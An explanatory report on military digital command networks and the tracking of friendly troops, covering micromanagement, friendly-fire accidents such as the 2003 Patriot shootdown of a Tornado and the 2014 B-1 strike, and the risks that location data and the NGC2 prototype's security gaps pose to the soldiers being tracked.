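Micromanagement is also older than the screens. Generals in London telegraphed daily plans to the Crimean front in the 1850s, and in 1975 an American commander received so much advice from Washington during the rescue of a cargo ship, the *Mayaguez*, that he turned his radios off. Lamb, who examined operations from Vietnam onwards, argues that they failed mostly because of unclear missions and incoherent strategy, and that people blame civilian meddling too readily. He adds that senior officers are responsible for more unproductive micromanagement than presidents and defence secretaries. If he is right, screens make micromanagement easier, but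 removing them would not make an army's orders clearer.

Businesses may have gone through something similar. Nextgov (2017) cites a Harvard Business School study which found that chief executives became more directly involved in daily affairs between 1986 and 2006, roughly when personal computers arrived in offices. The timing doesn't show that computers caused the change, and executives had other reasons to change how they worked. The same article reports that General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, wanted leaders to accept some failure from subordinates. Accepting failure is harder when everyone up to the Pentagon can watch it happen live.

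### What the trials measured

The US Army ran its first large trial in March 1997, when a brigade with networked computers in its vehicles fought the resident mock enemy at a training centre in the Californian desert. The General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, later reported that fewer than 30 per cent of the digital messages got through. The brigade showed no clear gain in the damage it did, the losses it took or how fast it fought. The equipment performed poorly, but the trial hardly tested the theory, because soldiers can't share a picture of the battlefield when most of their messages are lost.

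Supporters got much better numbers from a study by RAND, an American research organisation. *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (Gonzales, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) compared attacks by two brigades on a mock village at a training centre in Louisiana. One was a Stryker brigade, which rides in eight-wheeled armoured vehicles linked by a digital network, and the other was a light infantry brigade with no such network.

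| Measure | Light infantry brigade | Stryker brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information, on the researchers' scale | about 10% | about 80% |
| Time needed for a command decision | about 24 hours | about 3 hours |
| Own losses for each enemy loss | about 10 | about 1 |

These differences are large, but the Stryker brigade also had armoured vehicles and its own reconnaissance and intelligence units, so we can't attribute the whole improvement in losses to its network. The three measures also don't record who made the decisions, and a brigade whose commander micromanaged it skilfully could have done well on all three.

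To test the micromanagement claim directly, researchers would give the same commanders a detailed map in some runs and a coarse one in others, and count how many of their orders bypassed their immediate subordinates. Neither the 1997 trial nor the Stryker study did this. Without such a count, a faster decision could mean that a lieutenant no longer had to wait for permission, or that a colonel had stopped consulting the lieutenant.

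Recent American experience doesn't settle the question either. The troops in the Mojave Desert found NGC2's location tracking useful, but that is little evidence of who made the decisions. In an earlier exercise, artillery soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division received new software on a Sunday night, trained on it on Monday and used it for live firing that afternoon, which suggests it was easy to learn, at least for people whose main job is to process such data.

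*Data Defeat*, by Major C. Wayne Culbreth, raises a concern about company commanders. A brigade commander has a staff of about 150 to interpret the map and the video. A captain commanding a company may be looking at much the same picture on a tablet in a basement under shellfire, with a deputy who is busy with supplies, a first sergeant who is moving casualties and a radio operator. The brigade staff can also send typed instructions directly to the captain's device, or even to a platoon leader's.

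Culbreth compares this to the French army's "methodical battle" of 1940, a doctrine of central control and careful synchronisation that could not keep pace with the German advance. He gives no measurements to support his argument, and he develops decision-support tools for tactical commanders, so he has an interest in the problem. Anyone can still check his point about staff numbers. A shared map gives the brigade and the company the same data, but the brigade has far more people to read it.

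### Directing infantry by drone in Ukraine

Ukrainian commanders often watch their infantry through a drone's camera, so they can see soldiers who carry no tracker. The RUSI study draws on conversations up to August 2025 with Ukrainian personnel at platoon level and above, mostly in units that had done unusually well. It found that company command posts normally use a drone to watch troops as they move and to coordinate what happens around them. An infantry advance has to fit in with artillery, air defence and electronic jamming, none of which a squad in a tree line can see.

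In the seven-man squads that RUSI describes, some decisions stay with the squad commander, who coordinates the two fireteams as they take turns moving and covering each other. The officer at the screen is the squad's own company commander or someone on his staff, who ranks far below Singer's brigadier in Baghdad. Close direction by an officer two levels up who knows the soldiers and the ground may be ordinary supervision, with the screen giving him a better view.

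Ukrainian officers told RUSI that, by their own estimates, attackers lose about 5 per cent of their force in successful attacks using these methods in favourable terrain, 10 per cent in unfavourable terrain, and up to 50 per cent in failed assaults without them. The methods include days of reconnaissance, mining and bombardment before any infantry moves, so the figures don't measure the effect of the live video alone.

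Russian command posts steer their infantry more closely. According to RUSI, they send soldiers forward in groups of two to five, follow them by drone and guide them to where they are supposed to dig in. Each man wears a radio at his neck and a low-slung torch to light the ground he steps on. This lets command posts use men with very little training. RUSI judges that Russian attacks now inflict casualties more effectively but remain inefficient, partly because the army keeps wearing out its infantry.

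Commanders can also use drones to oversee their own soldiers. Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops use drones as shepherds for infantry on Pokrovsk front* (2025) describes an intercepted exchange in which a soldier reports that he is wounded and his commander orders him to keep going. This is a Ukrainian account of the enemy, and published intercepts like this one have been selected. But RUSI's independent description of drone-guided infantry makes the general picture credible.

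Practice varies considerably among Ukrainian commanders. In Defense One's *How One Millennial Ukrainian Is Defeating Russians* (2023), a battalion commander with the call sign K-2 says his unit uses drones to coordinate battles in real time and may have ten in the air at once. But when he plans an operation, he asks his staff for solutions and chooses among them. "I make the decisions, but the whole command does the thinking," he said. A battalion commander near Kharkiv, call sign Thunder, barely looked away from his monitors while DW visited his basement post, but he was watching for approaching Russians, which an officer can do all day without micromanaging anyone.

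The Pulitzer Center's *Battling Under a Canopy of Drones* (2024) follows an assault battalion preparing to retake a settlement near Kupyansk. An officer with the call sign Perun ran its operations from a basement with drone footage on the monitors. His superiors phoned him every day to demand an immediate attack. When the lieutenant who would lead the assault asked for more men, Perun called the idea stupid and explained why, but he let the lieutenant decide, provided he said how many more he wanted and what they were for. The lieutenant kept the plan as it was.

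Perun's superiors pressured him by telephone, so they didn't need live video to meddle. He chose to attack in heavy snow, which would ground the drones on both sides. "We need to do it blindly," he said. He was willing to lose sight of his own soldiers to keep the Russians from seeing them, which only makes sense if he trusted his lieutenant to manage without him.

Command culture probably explains much of this variation, since the same army, with much the same equipment, has both imposed orders from above and left decisions to junior officers. Kyiv Independent reported scandals around brigade commanders and stories of "suicidal" orders passed down the chain of command in the second half of 2024. Yet early in the war, Ukraine's leadership had given small units and junior officers wide freedom to decide, because no headquarters could direct hundreds of missions along a front of more than 1,000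 kilometres (Bondar, 2025, *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield*). Small Wars Journal's *Decentralize or Defeat* (2026) argues that the drone network has likewise moved both observation and decisions down to the lowest levels.

A command post full of screens may still lack the information that would let units coordinate by themselves. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025) describes a visit to a Ukrainian drone regiment's command post, where staff were tracking a Russian tank while their own armed drone flew towards it. The tank suddenly blew up, and the staff could only guess that infantry nearby had hit it with a small attack drone. They could see the enemy well but did not know what their own side was about to do, which is the problem that supporters of a shared picture of friendly forces want to solve.

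### When the connection drops

A headquarters that directs every move must stay connected to every squad. *Sound of Silence*, from CEPA, an American think tank that studies Europe, describes Russian troops who attacked near Huliaipole after losing communications. Ukrainian drones, artillery and infantry killed as many as 15 of them. To guard against losing contact, some Ukrainian units have fitted up to 15 communication links to a single robot. CEPA argues that if all the links fail, only mission command helps, because a junior officer who understands the purpose of the attack can carry on or call it off.

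Losing the command post has a similar effect to losing the link. CEPA says a Russian regimental post has 12 to 15 officers and a battalion post around 10, and warns that losing a post can paralyse the unit. Intercepted conversations suggest that these officers micromanage the units below them with directions, threats and curses. Concentrating more decisions in one post increases the harm to the army if a missile hits it.

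A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. If position reports stop arriving but orders still go out, headquarters may direct a unit based on where it was twenty minutes ago. Roger McDermott, a specialist in Russian military thought, describes a case from 1915 in Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*. Aleksandr Svechin, who commanded a Russian regiment, received an order to stay in place hours after his regiment had begun withdrawing. His division then reprimanded him for disobeying. A few days later, during a night withdrawal with communications disrupted, he left the movement largely to his battalion commanders, and the regiment reached its new line in good order. The account of that success is Svechin's own. A commander whose screen shows an old position can also send an order that no longer fits what the unit is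 doing.

McDermott concludes that decentralisation without competent subordinates produces disorder. A lieutenant becomes competent partly by making decisions and living with the results, and a general who keeps stepping in takes that practice away, even if he is right each time. A former drone squadron commander told Singer in 2006 that he feared a lieutenant who learns that "the guys in the back are smarter" would one day be a colonel or a general with no experience of making decisions.

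That was a prediction, and testing it would take a study of officers' careers. As long as good instructions keep arriving, headquarters may not be able to tell a lieutenant who would have made the right choice alone from one who only waits for instructions. The difference shows when the instructions stop, so an army that never switches off the network in training may not learn which kind of lieutenants it has until an enemy cuts the network.

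## Does tracking friendly troops prevent friendly fire?

Friendly fire is an attack that hits the attacker's own side, and preventing it is one of the main reasons for putting friendly troops on the map. Tracking can prevent it when the friendly unit has a working transmitter, its reported position is recent and the person about to fire sees it. Tracking has probably saved lives, but the casualty figures can't show how many. In the best-documented accidents, people fired because they had no signal from their own side or misread the one they had.

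### Where friends are and what is in the sights

A crew can avoid hitting friendly forces by knowing where they are, which militaries call situational awareness, and keeping its fire away from them. It can also identify the particular vehicle, aircraft or person it is about to shoot, which is known as combat identification.

Position tracking can help prevent friendly fire when the shooter only needs to know where friendly troops are. An artillery officer who sees a platoon's symbol in a village can refuse to shell the village without seeing the platoon itself. A tank gunner has a harder problem, because he has to identify each target. His thermal sight may show three hot shapes two kilometres away, while his map shows one friendly vehicle somewhere near them. That is a reason to be careful, but the map doesn't show which shape is the friendly vehicle, or whether that vehicle is behind a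 hill and all three shapes are enemies. If the position report is a minute old, matching the symbol to a shape is even harder.

Identification therefore relies on other devices. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, in which a radio signal triggers an aircraft's transponder to send back a code. Soldiers at night may wear infrared strobes, small flashing lights invisible to the naked eye but visible through night-vision goggles. Both devices can confirm friends but not enemies, since an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

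Identification also has to be quick. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2003) points out that a delay of seconds can be fatal to troops who have found a likely target. The US military promised after the 1991 Gulf War to do better at avoiding friendly fire but then dropped its most advanced programme for doing so, according to The Seattle Times' *'Friendly fire' kills 18 Kurd fighters* (2003). When it invaded Iraq in 2003, it had trackers in some vehicles but had made less progress on helping gunners identify the vehicles in their sights.

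### What the casualty figures can show

The usual baseline is the 1991 Gulf War, in which American fire killed 35 of the 148 US service members who died in combat. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, gives this share as 24 per cent. The Pentagon had first counted 11 such deaths. Investigators raised the number after testing for the chemical traces that American munitions leave behind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*. The count of 35 excludes allies, such as the nine British soldiers whom American aircraft killed in their armoured vehicles.

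Friendly fire was supposedly much rarer in earlier wars. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire*, the US Army officer Charles Shrader studied 269 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and estimated that friendly fire accounted for under 2 per cent of casualties. In the same article, an Army doctor named Sa'adah called such numbers nonsense and argued that casualty surveys showed rates five or even ten times as high. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2011) gives higher figures again, but doesn't name the research behind them.

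| Estimate | What it covers | Second World War to Vietnam | Gulf War, 1991 | Iraq from 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrader | Killed and wounded | Under 2% | – | – |
| Sa'adah | Casualty surveys | About 10%, possibly 20% | – | – |
| Pentagon | Deaths in combat | – | 24% | – |
| Pentagon | Killed and wounded | – | 17% | – |
| StrategyPage | "Casualties" | 18% to 39%, depending on the war | 49% | 7% |

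The fall from 49 to 7 per cent in the last row may overstate the benefit of tracking. The 49 per cent is at least twice the official figure for 1991, which is a reason to distrust the 7 per cent as well.

Even a correct 7 per cent would not show that tracking worked, because the share also falls when the enemy kills more people. If friendly fire had killed the same 35 Americans in 1991 but a total of 500 had died in combat, the share would have been 7 per cent. In Iraq, roadside bombs caused a large part of American deaths after the invasion, and there were few tank battles like those of 1991. Both changes would have lowered the share even without tracking.

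Measured per soldier, however, friendly-fire deaths were slightly higher in the 2003 Iraq war, when American forces had trackers, than in the 1991 war. StrategyPage counted 17 known deaths among 200,000 American troops in 2003, or 8.5 per 100,000. The official count for 1991 was 35 deaths among about 500,000 troops, or 7 per 100,000. The fighting in 2003 was also more intense and more often in towns.

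These numbers could change depending on how deaths in a single battle are counted. On 23 March 2003, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of Marines at Nasiriyah, during a battle in which 18 Marines died. Enemy fire killed eight of them, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released*, but investigators could not determine what killed the other ten. Those ten deaths equal more than half of StrategyPage's total for the year.

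The typical accident had also changed before trackers arrived. According to the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, aircraft and artillery caused almost 75 per cent of friendly-fire incidents in earlier twentieth-century wars. Deseret News' *Friendly fire killed 35 of 148 Americans in Gulf* reports that in 1991, 16 of 28 incidents were between ground forces, and these killed 24 of the 35 Americans who died from friendly fire. Comparing incidents before and after trackers were introduced would therefore mix different wars, weapons and standards of investigation. Exercises would give a fairer test, because an army could send similar units through the same battle with and without trackers and count every simulated shot at friendly troops.

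### A bomb on the controller's own position

On 5 December 2001, a B-52 bomber dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb north of Kandahar, Afghanistan, killing three US Special Forces soldiers and five of their Afghan allies. Pentagon officials first said the bomb had exploded about 100 metres from the troops, according to the *Defense Department Report, December 5*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* said the bomb had missed its mark.

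The later explanation was almost the opposite. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* recounts that an Air Force controller on the ground used a handheld satellite-navigation receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position, then changed its battery. When the device restarted, it showed his own coordinates, and he didn't realise this. The bomb hit those coordinates, on the crest of a hill where Americans and Afghans had been planning their next move. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* describes the crater, still there months later.

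Officials blamed poor training, but the design seems at least as much to blame, since a device used to aim bombs should not replace the target's position with its user's without warning.

The controller's receiver had measured his position correctly, but nothing in the coordinates indicated whether they marked a friend or an enemy. On a shared map, the target symbol would have appeared on top of the friendly one, giving anyone who looked a reason to stop. Tracking is best suited to preventing this kind of accident, as long as the target and the friend appear on the same screen before the bomb falls.

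### Patriot crews and allied aircraft

Air defence crews depend more on identification, because they fire at whatever object their radar is following. The Patriot, an American missile system, shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. Its computer tracks and classifies objects while the crew supervises. In the best-documented accident of 2003, the crew made the decision to fire.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

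The inquiry found a chain of faults behind that symbol:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world, so it was broad enough for a descending Tornado to fit. The inquiry thought that it should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, which didn't trigger a warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started.
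- The battery could send the encrypted IFF query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

The Ministry of Defence calls this last condition "autonomous" operation, meaning that a battery is working without its own link to headquarters. The term doesn't mean that the machine fired by itself.

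The crew's training encouraged them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which made automation bias more likely. The inquiry concluded that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. At the time, though, waiting also carried a risk, because a minute's delay could have killed the crew if the symbol had been correct. FlightGlobal reported that the crew was watching up to 50 tracks at the time and that the same installation had shot down an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

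On 2 April, ten days later, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). The Tornado inquiry covered only the British aircraft, so the causes it listed may not apply to White's death. The inquiry does show that a friendly aircraft whose transponder doesn't respond can meet every condition for an attack.

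On 2 March, during the 2026 war with Iran, friendly fire destroyed three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command at first blamed Kuwaiti air defences in general, but a preliminary investigation pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, who fired three missiles at the jets, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), citing the same newspaper, reports that Kuwait was under drone attack and that its forces, on high alert, declared the F-15s hostile when the jets appeared on radar.

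In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* that Congressional Research Service data listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses. This confirms the type of accident but does not explain how it happened. The public account does not establish whether the F-15s' transponders were working or what the Kuwaiti pilot could see. An American map showing all three jets in the right place could have helped only if its information had reached his cockpit or someone who could order him not to fire.

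### Strobes that the bomber could not see

Position reports and identification both failed in the 2014 strike in Afghanistan. The fullest account is U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014). On the evening of 9 June, after a day of searching for insurgents, US Special Forces and Afghan soldiers were waiting for helicopters at three pickup points in a valley in Zabul province. A B-1 bomber circled above them.

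At 19:49 the controller directing the bomber reported that one group was under fire. Some of its men climbed a nearby ridge to shoot back, and the sergeant in charge later followed. Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident* explains that the group radioed that soldiers had moved, but the news did not properly reach the controller or the ground commander. Both were more than a kilometre away.

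The bomber's crew saw muzzle flashes on the ridge. The controller told them that only friendly troops had infrared strobes, so anyone else at that spot was an enemy. He asked whether they could see any strobes, and they said no.

At least one of the men on the ridge was wearing a working strobe, but the bomber's targeting camera, called the Sniper pod, could not detect it. The strobe flashed at a wavelength of 0.81 to 0.91 micrometres, and the pod could detect infrared markers only between 3.3 and 5.0 micrometres. One pilot also searched with night-vision goggles, but these could pick up a strobe from at most 7,000 metres, and the aircraft was more than 8,000 metres away.

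The entire crew, the controller, other Air Force aviators and many ground units believed that the pod could see strobes, and the relevant manuals didn't mention that it couldn't. *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018) reports that B-1 crews later stressed that the problem is with the pod and is not unique to their aircraft. If they are right, sending another aircraft with the same pod would not have made the soldiers visible.

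The position reports should still have stopped the attack. The controller told the crew that the nearest friendly troops were 300 metres west of the target. The group's last reported position was about 150 metres to the southeast, and that position was still on the pod's screen. The bomber took roughly 21 minutes and four passes to release its bombs, and nobody challenged the contradiction in that time. Two bombs killed five American soldiers and one Afghan.

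Central Command concluded that following standard procedures and communicating effectively would have prevented the deaths. The Washington Times (2015) reported that by April 2015 the military had neither relieved nor charged anyone directly involved.

Individual trackers would probably have saved the six men if the cockpit had displayed the men's current positions. But equipment was failing on the ridge. One soldier's radio had a broken transmit button, and the sergeant called another man back because his battery was dead. The controller had left behind a satellite-navigation receiver and a computer with mapping software. The aircrew had mapping software but sketched the positions on a card. With trackers, nobody would have needed to pass coordinates by voice, but somebody would still have had to compare the map with the target.

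### What a missing symbol means

The Patriot crew and the controller in Afghanistan both took the absence of a friendly signal as evidence of an enemy. That inference has some basis, but its strength depends on how reliably they would have seen a signal from a friendly force.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some men on a ridge are friends. A sensor that detects 95 per cent of friendly strobes looks at them and sees none. If F stands for "friends" and N for "no signal", Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

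P(F | N) = P(N | F) × P(F) / [P(N | F) × P(F) + P(N | not F) × P(not F)]

= 0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) ≈ 0.006

The chance that they are friends falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If the sensor can't detect strobes at all, P(N | F) is 1 and the chance stays at 10 per cent. A radio report of "no strobes" then gives no evidence about whether they are friends, but it sounds the same as a report based on a sensor that can detect strobes.

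These accidents involved a transponder and a strobe, but the same reasoning applies to a blank patch on a tracking map. The mistake is more tempting when the map shows most of the force. An officer who sees only a few friendly symbols knows that the picture is incomplete. A map that shows 95 per cent of a force of 9,000 looks complete, but 450 soldiers are missing from it. They are unlikely to be a random sample, because they will include soldiers with dead batteries, soldiers inside buildings and infantry who have left a vehicle fitted with a tracker. Many of these may be close to the fighting.

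Allied troops may also be missing from the American tracking system, and giving every American a transmitter would not show where those allies are. Afghans died in both bombings described here, and an American air strike killed 18 Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq in April 2003.

The absence of a friendly symbol on the screen does not protect civilians, because neither they nor the enemy send position reports. In a district of 100 people, there might be 20 friendly soldiers, 20 enemy fighters and 60 civilians. If tracking marks 19 of the 20 friendly soldiers, 81 people remain unmarked, and 74 per cent of them are civilians. An officer who assumed that every unmarked person was an enemy would be wrong about three times out of four.

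### Compared with no tracking at all

Supporters of tracking can reply that judging it by these cases means comparing it with a perfect map, which no army has ever had. Without trackers, troops report their positions by voice, and someone has to remember them or write them down. Troops used roughly this method in 2014, when a false position went unchallenged for about 20 minutes. A tracker that fails one time in twenty may still be far better than this.

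The reply is strong, but its force depends on what people do with their other checks once they have a tracker. Let m be the chance that a friend has no correct symbol, c the chance that the other checks miss him when there is no tracking, and c′ the chance that they miss him once crews have it. If the failures are independent, tracking makes friends safer when:

m × c′ < c

Suppose crews without a map fail to recognise friendly troops 10 per cent of the time. If they get a map that lacks a correct symbol for 5 per cent of friendly troops, and they keep up their other checks as before, the error rate falls to 0.5 per cent. If they rely on the map alone, the rate is 5 per cent, still half the original. But if jamming or broken radios raise the share of missing symbols to 20 per cent, crews who rely on the map alone make twice as many mistakes as crews with no map.

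The failures are also unlikely to be fully independent. In 2014, the controller didn't learn that the soldiers had moved because communications were poor, and the same hills and broken radios could have blocked a tracker's reports. This makes the real benefit smaller than the multiplication suggests, though probably still worth having.

For civilians, m is always 1, so tracking can't directly reduce the risk to them, and any loosening of the other checks increases it. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that fear of hitting friendly troops has long restrained combat tactics. A commander whose map shows no friendly troops near a target may feel free to fire sooner, abandoning some of the caution that may also have protected civilians. How often this happens is unknown, and an army that judged tracking only by its own casualties would not find out.

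## What risks does tracking create for the soldiers who are tracked?

The position report that stops friendly artillery from shelling a soldier may also help an enemy find her. An enemy can detect the radio signal that carries the report, or break into the database that stores it. An intruder who can change the data could move or delete her symbol on the commander's screen. Her own army may also keep the report long after the battle and use it in an investigation or a decision about her promotion.

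### What radios and phones give away

Encryption hides the contents of a position report, but an enemy with suitable receivers can still detect the signal and estimate where it came from. One short transmission from a wood reveals little, but many transmitters around a farmhouse suggest a headquarters, which is a much more valuable target. *Army units must trim command posts, add drones to survive* (South, 2024) reported that US Army units were already testing smaller command posts in 2024. The Army has since given several divisions equipment for setting up and packing away a command post quickly, according to *Army Modernization* (GAO, 2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

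Soldiers' private phones have caused the best-known leaks. In November 2017 Strava, an app on which runners and cyclists share their routes, published a world map of its users' activity. Two months later an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that the map, though it contained no names, showed the outlines of military bases. Foreign soldiers were among the few people who used such apps in the deserts of Syria and Afghanistan, so their jogging routes stood out. In August 2018 the Pentagon barred deployed personnel from using location functions without permission.

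In August 2026 Sky News found more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in US Central Command's area, which includes the Middle East, according to Task & Purpose. Most used their real names, according to *Абсурден гаф*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian account of the investigation. The workouts also showed troops leaving the region in the weeks before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. An American navy contractor had regularly recorded runs around the base in Manama, Bahrain. His recordings stopped for two days, then resumed in the grounds of the Crowne Plaza hotel. A missile later hit the hotel, which had contracts to house American defence personnel, according to the Financial Times.

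This doesn't prove that Iran saw his runs, however damning it looks. Iran also had Russian intelligence and satellite images, and public maps label the accommodation and gyms on some American bases, according to a Bellingcat investigation quoted in Crowe's *Online Maps Reveal Sensitive Information on U.S. Military Bases* (2026). Timing is weak evidence too. UNIAN's *Військові США "спалили" розташування баз на Близькому сході через фітнес-застосунок* describes a workout posted from an air base in Jordan on 16 July, the day before an Iranian attack killed three American soldiers there. But if soldiers at a base post workouts on most days, almost any attack on it will come within a day of one.

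The best official evidence concerns location data that phone apps collect and brokers resell, often for advertising. In April 2026 Central Command wrote that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using such data to target or watch its personnel. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other lawmakers called this the first official confirmation from an active war zone. Central Command gave no details and didn't connect any particular death to the data. The lawmakers wanted the military to turn off location sharing automatically on phones in the field, so that soldiers wouldn't have to remember to do it. An expert told the Financial Times that someone had tried to locate specific American military phones, and that at least some of the blocked attempts could be linked to an Iranian mobile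 operator.

On New Year's Day 2023, Ukrainian rockets hit a building full of newly mobilised Russian soldiers in Makiivka, causing one of Russia's worst single losses in Ukraine. The Russian defence ministry announced 89 deaths and said that the soldiers' forbidden use of phones had given away their location. Phones may well have helped Ukraine find them, but the explanation was also convenient for the commanders who had put so many men in one building.

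None of these leaks came from an army's own tracking system. A thief who got into such a system could get more exact positions, with names or units attached. A half-hour-old position is of little use for finding a soldier on the march, but it can still locate one who is asleep. A few weeks of old positions could show where soldiers usually sleep, even if the thief never saw a live map. Iran has aimed at sleeping quarters and recreation facilities on American bases to cause a steady number of casualties, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026).

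### The memo about who could see what

In a memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the US Army technology officer responsible for authorising the Army's NGC2 prototype, wrote that the Army could not tell who was looking at the prototype's data: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The Army also could not verify that the software was secure. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carries the Reuters account of the memo.

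Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or job, and the system kept no log of what they did. If the data included a platoon's position, a supply clerk could in principle have looked up where it was sleeping without leaving a record. The prototype also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One contained 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli told the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetected access. The memo attributed the problems to what seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

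Anduril, which led the prototype work, replied that the memo was outdated and that the company had already dealt with the concerns. Its partner Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Palantir's statement could be true without contradicting Chiulli, who had also criticised outside applications and the lack of control over access. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army had helped the vendor sort through the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). He later told Reuters that many fixes had taken only days or weeks, but that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

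Access control seems to have taken longer. At a conference that October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said that the Army was introducing attribute-based access control, in which software compares facts about a user, such as job and clearance, with labels on the data before granting access. But he also asked "How do we get attribute-based access control?", according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, so the method was still partly a goal.

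Chiulli reviewed the prototype when it was only months old, and reviews are meant to find faults early. Long-established contractors have also produced systems with such faults. Fortune (2016) reported that the Pentagon's testers repeatedly found cybersecurity vulnerabilities in WIN-T, an earlier Army network from General Dynamics. The testers warned that the flaws also put other defence systems at risk because so many were connected.

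By July 2026 the Army had more control over the software. Officials said every application now went through code scans and a risk assessment before joining the system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. That is a clear improvement on a system in which nobody could see what users were doing, but a false alarm in battle could take away an application that soldiers need.

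Security can also make a system too awkward to use. In an earlier version, soldiers in moving vehicles had to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves. After commanders complained, the vendors let users log in once and kept other checks running in the background. This makes the tablet easier to use under fire, but an enemy could pick it up while it is still logged in, so the background checks matter more.

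Most of this evidence comes from Army officials. GAO examined the programme's schedule and costs and did not check whether Chiulli's complaints still applied, but it noted that the Army's evaluation of a test in January and February 2026 left a review of system vulnerabilities to later events. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress had considered withholding half of the programme's money until it had enough proof that the system worked.

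Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued in July 2026 that moving too slowly was the bigger danger, according to DVIDS. He has a point, because soldiers who wait for a new network keep using the old one, which has its own faults. But if the Army moves too fast and soldiers' positions leak, those soldiers will suffer most of the harm.

### False and altered symbols

An intruder who can change the map can do more harm than one who can only read it. If the intruder deletes a platoon's symbol, an artillery officer has one less reason not to fire at the village where the platoon is. The intruder might also stop an attack by placing a friendly symbol over an enemy position, or direct one at a farmhouse by marking it as enemy. A clerk who mistypes a coordinate could cause the same errors, so the system needs more than protection against intruders.

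In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. The civilian system behind those websites doesn't verify that a report comes from the ship it names. The case shows that false tracks can look ordinary. Exposing these took a separate source, the webcams. Military networks have stronger protections, so the case doesn't show that someone could do the same to NGC2.

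Checks like this work only if the sources are separate. With a shared data layer, the map and the artillery software may read the same altered record. They would then show the same error, and the officer could not detect it by comparing them.

Targeting software can make a false position harder to spot. A tool might use friendly positions to rule out dangerous strikes or to recommend which unit should attack. If one position is false, the commander may see only a sensible-looking list of options, not the coordinate behind it. A digital signature can show that a known device sent a report and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the right soldier was carrying the device or that its satellite signals were genuine. Before a strike close to friendly troops, a radio call to the platoon is slower but provides a separate check.

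### When a soldier's own army keeps the data

Stored position reports can show where a soldier slept, whom she spent time with and how often she visited a clinic, even though each report may be useful to a commander for only a minute. A watch that measures heart rate and sleep adds details she may not have told her doctor.

Some of this tracking is useful. A medic with several casualties could see whose pulse was failing, and an instructor could stop a march before a recruit collapsed from the heat. Old location data can also help a sick veteran show that she served near a toxic hazard. The US government already keeps exposure records that match the places and dates of people's service to known hazards.

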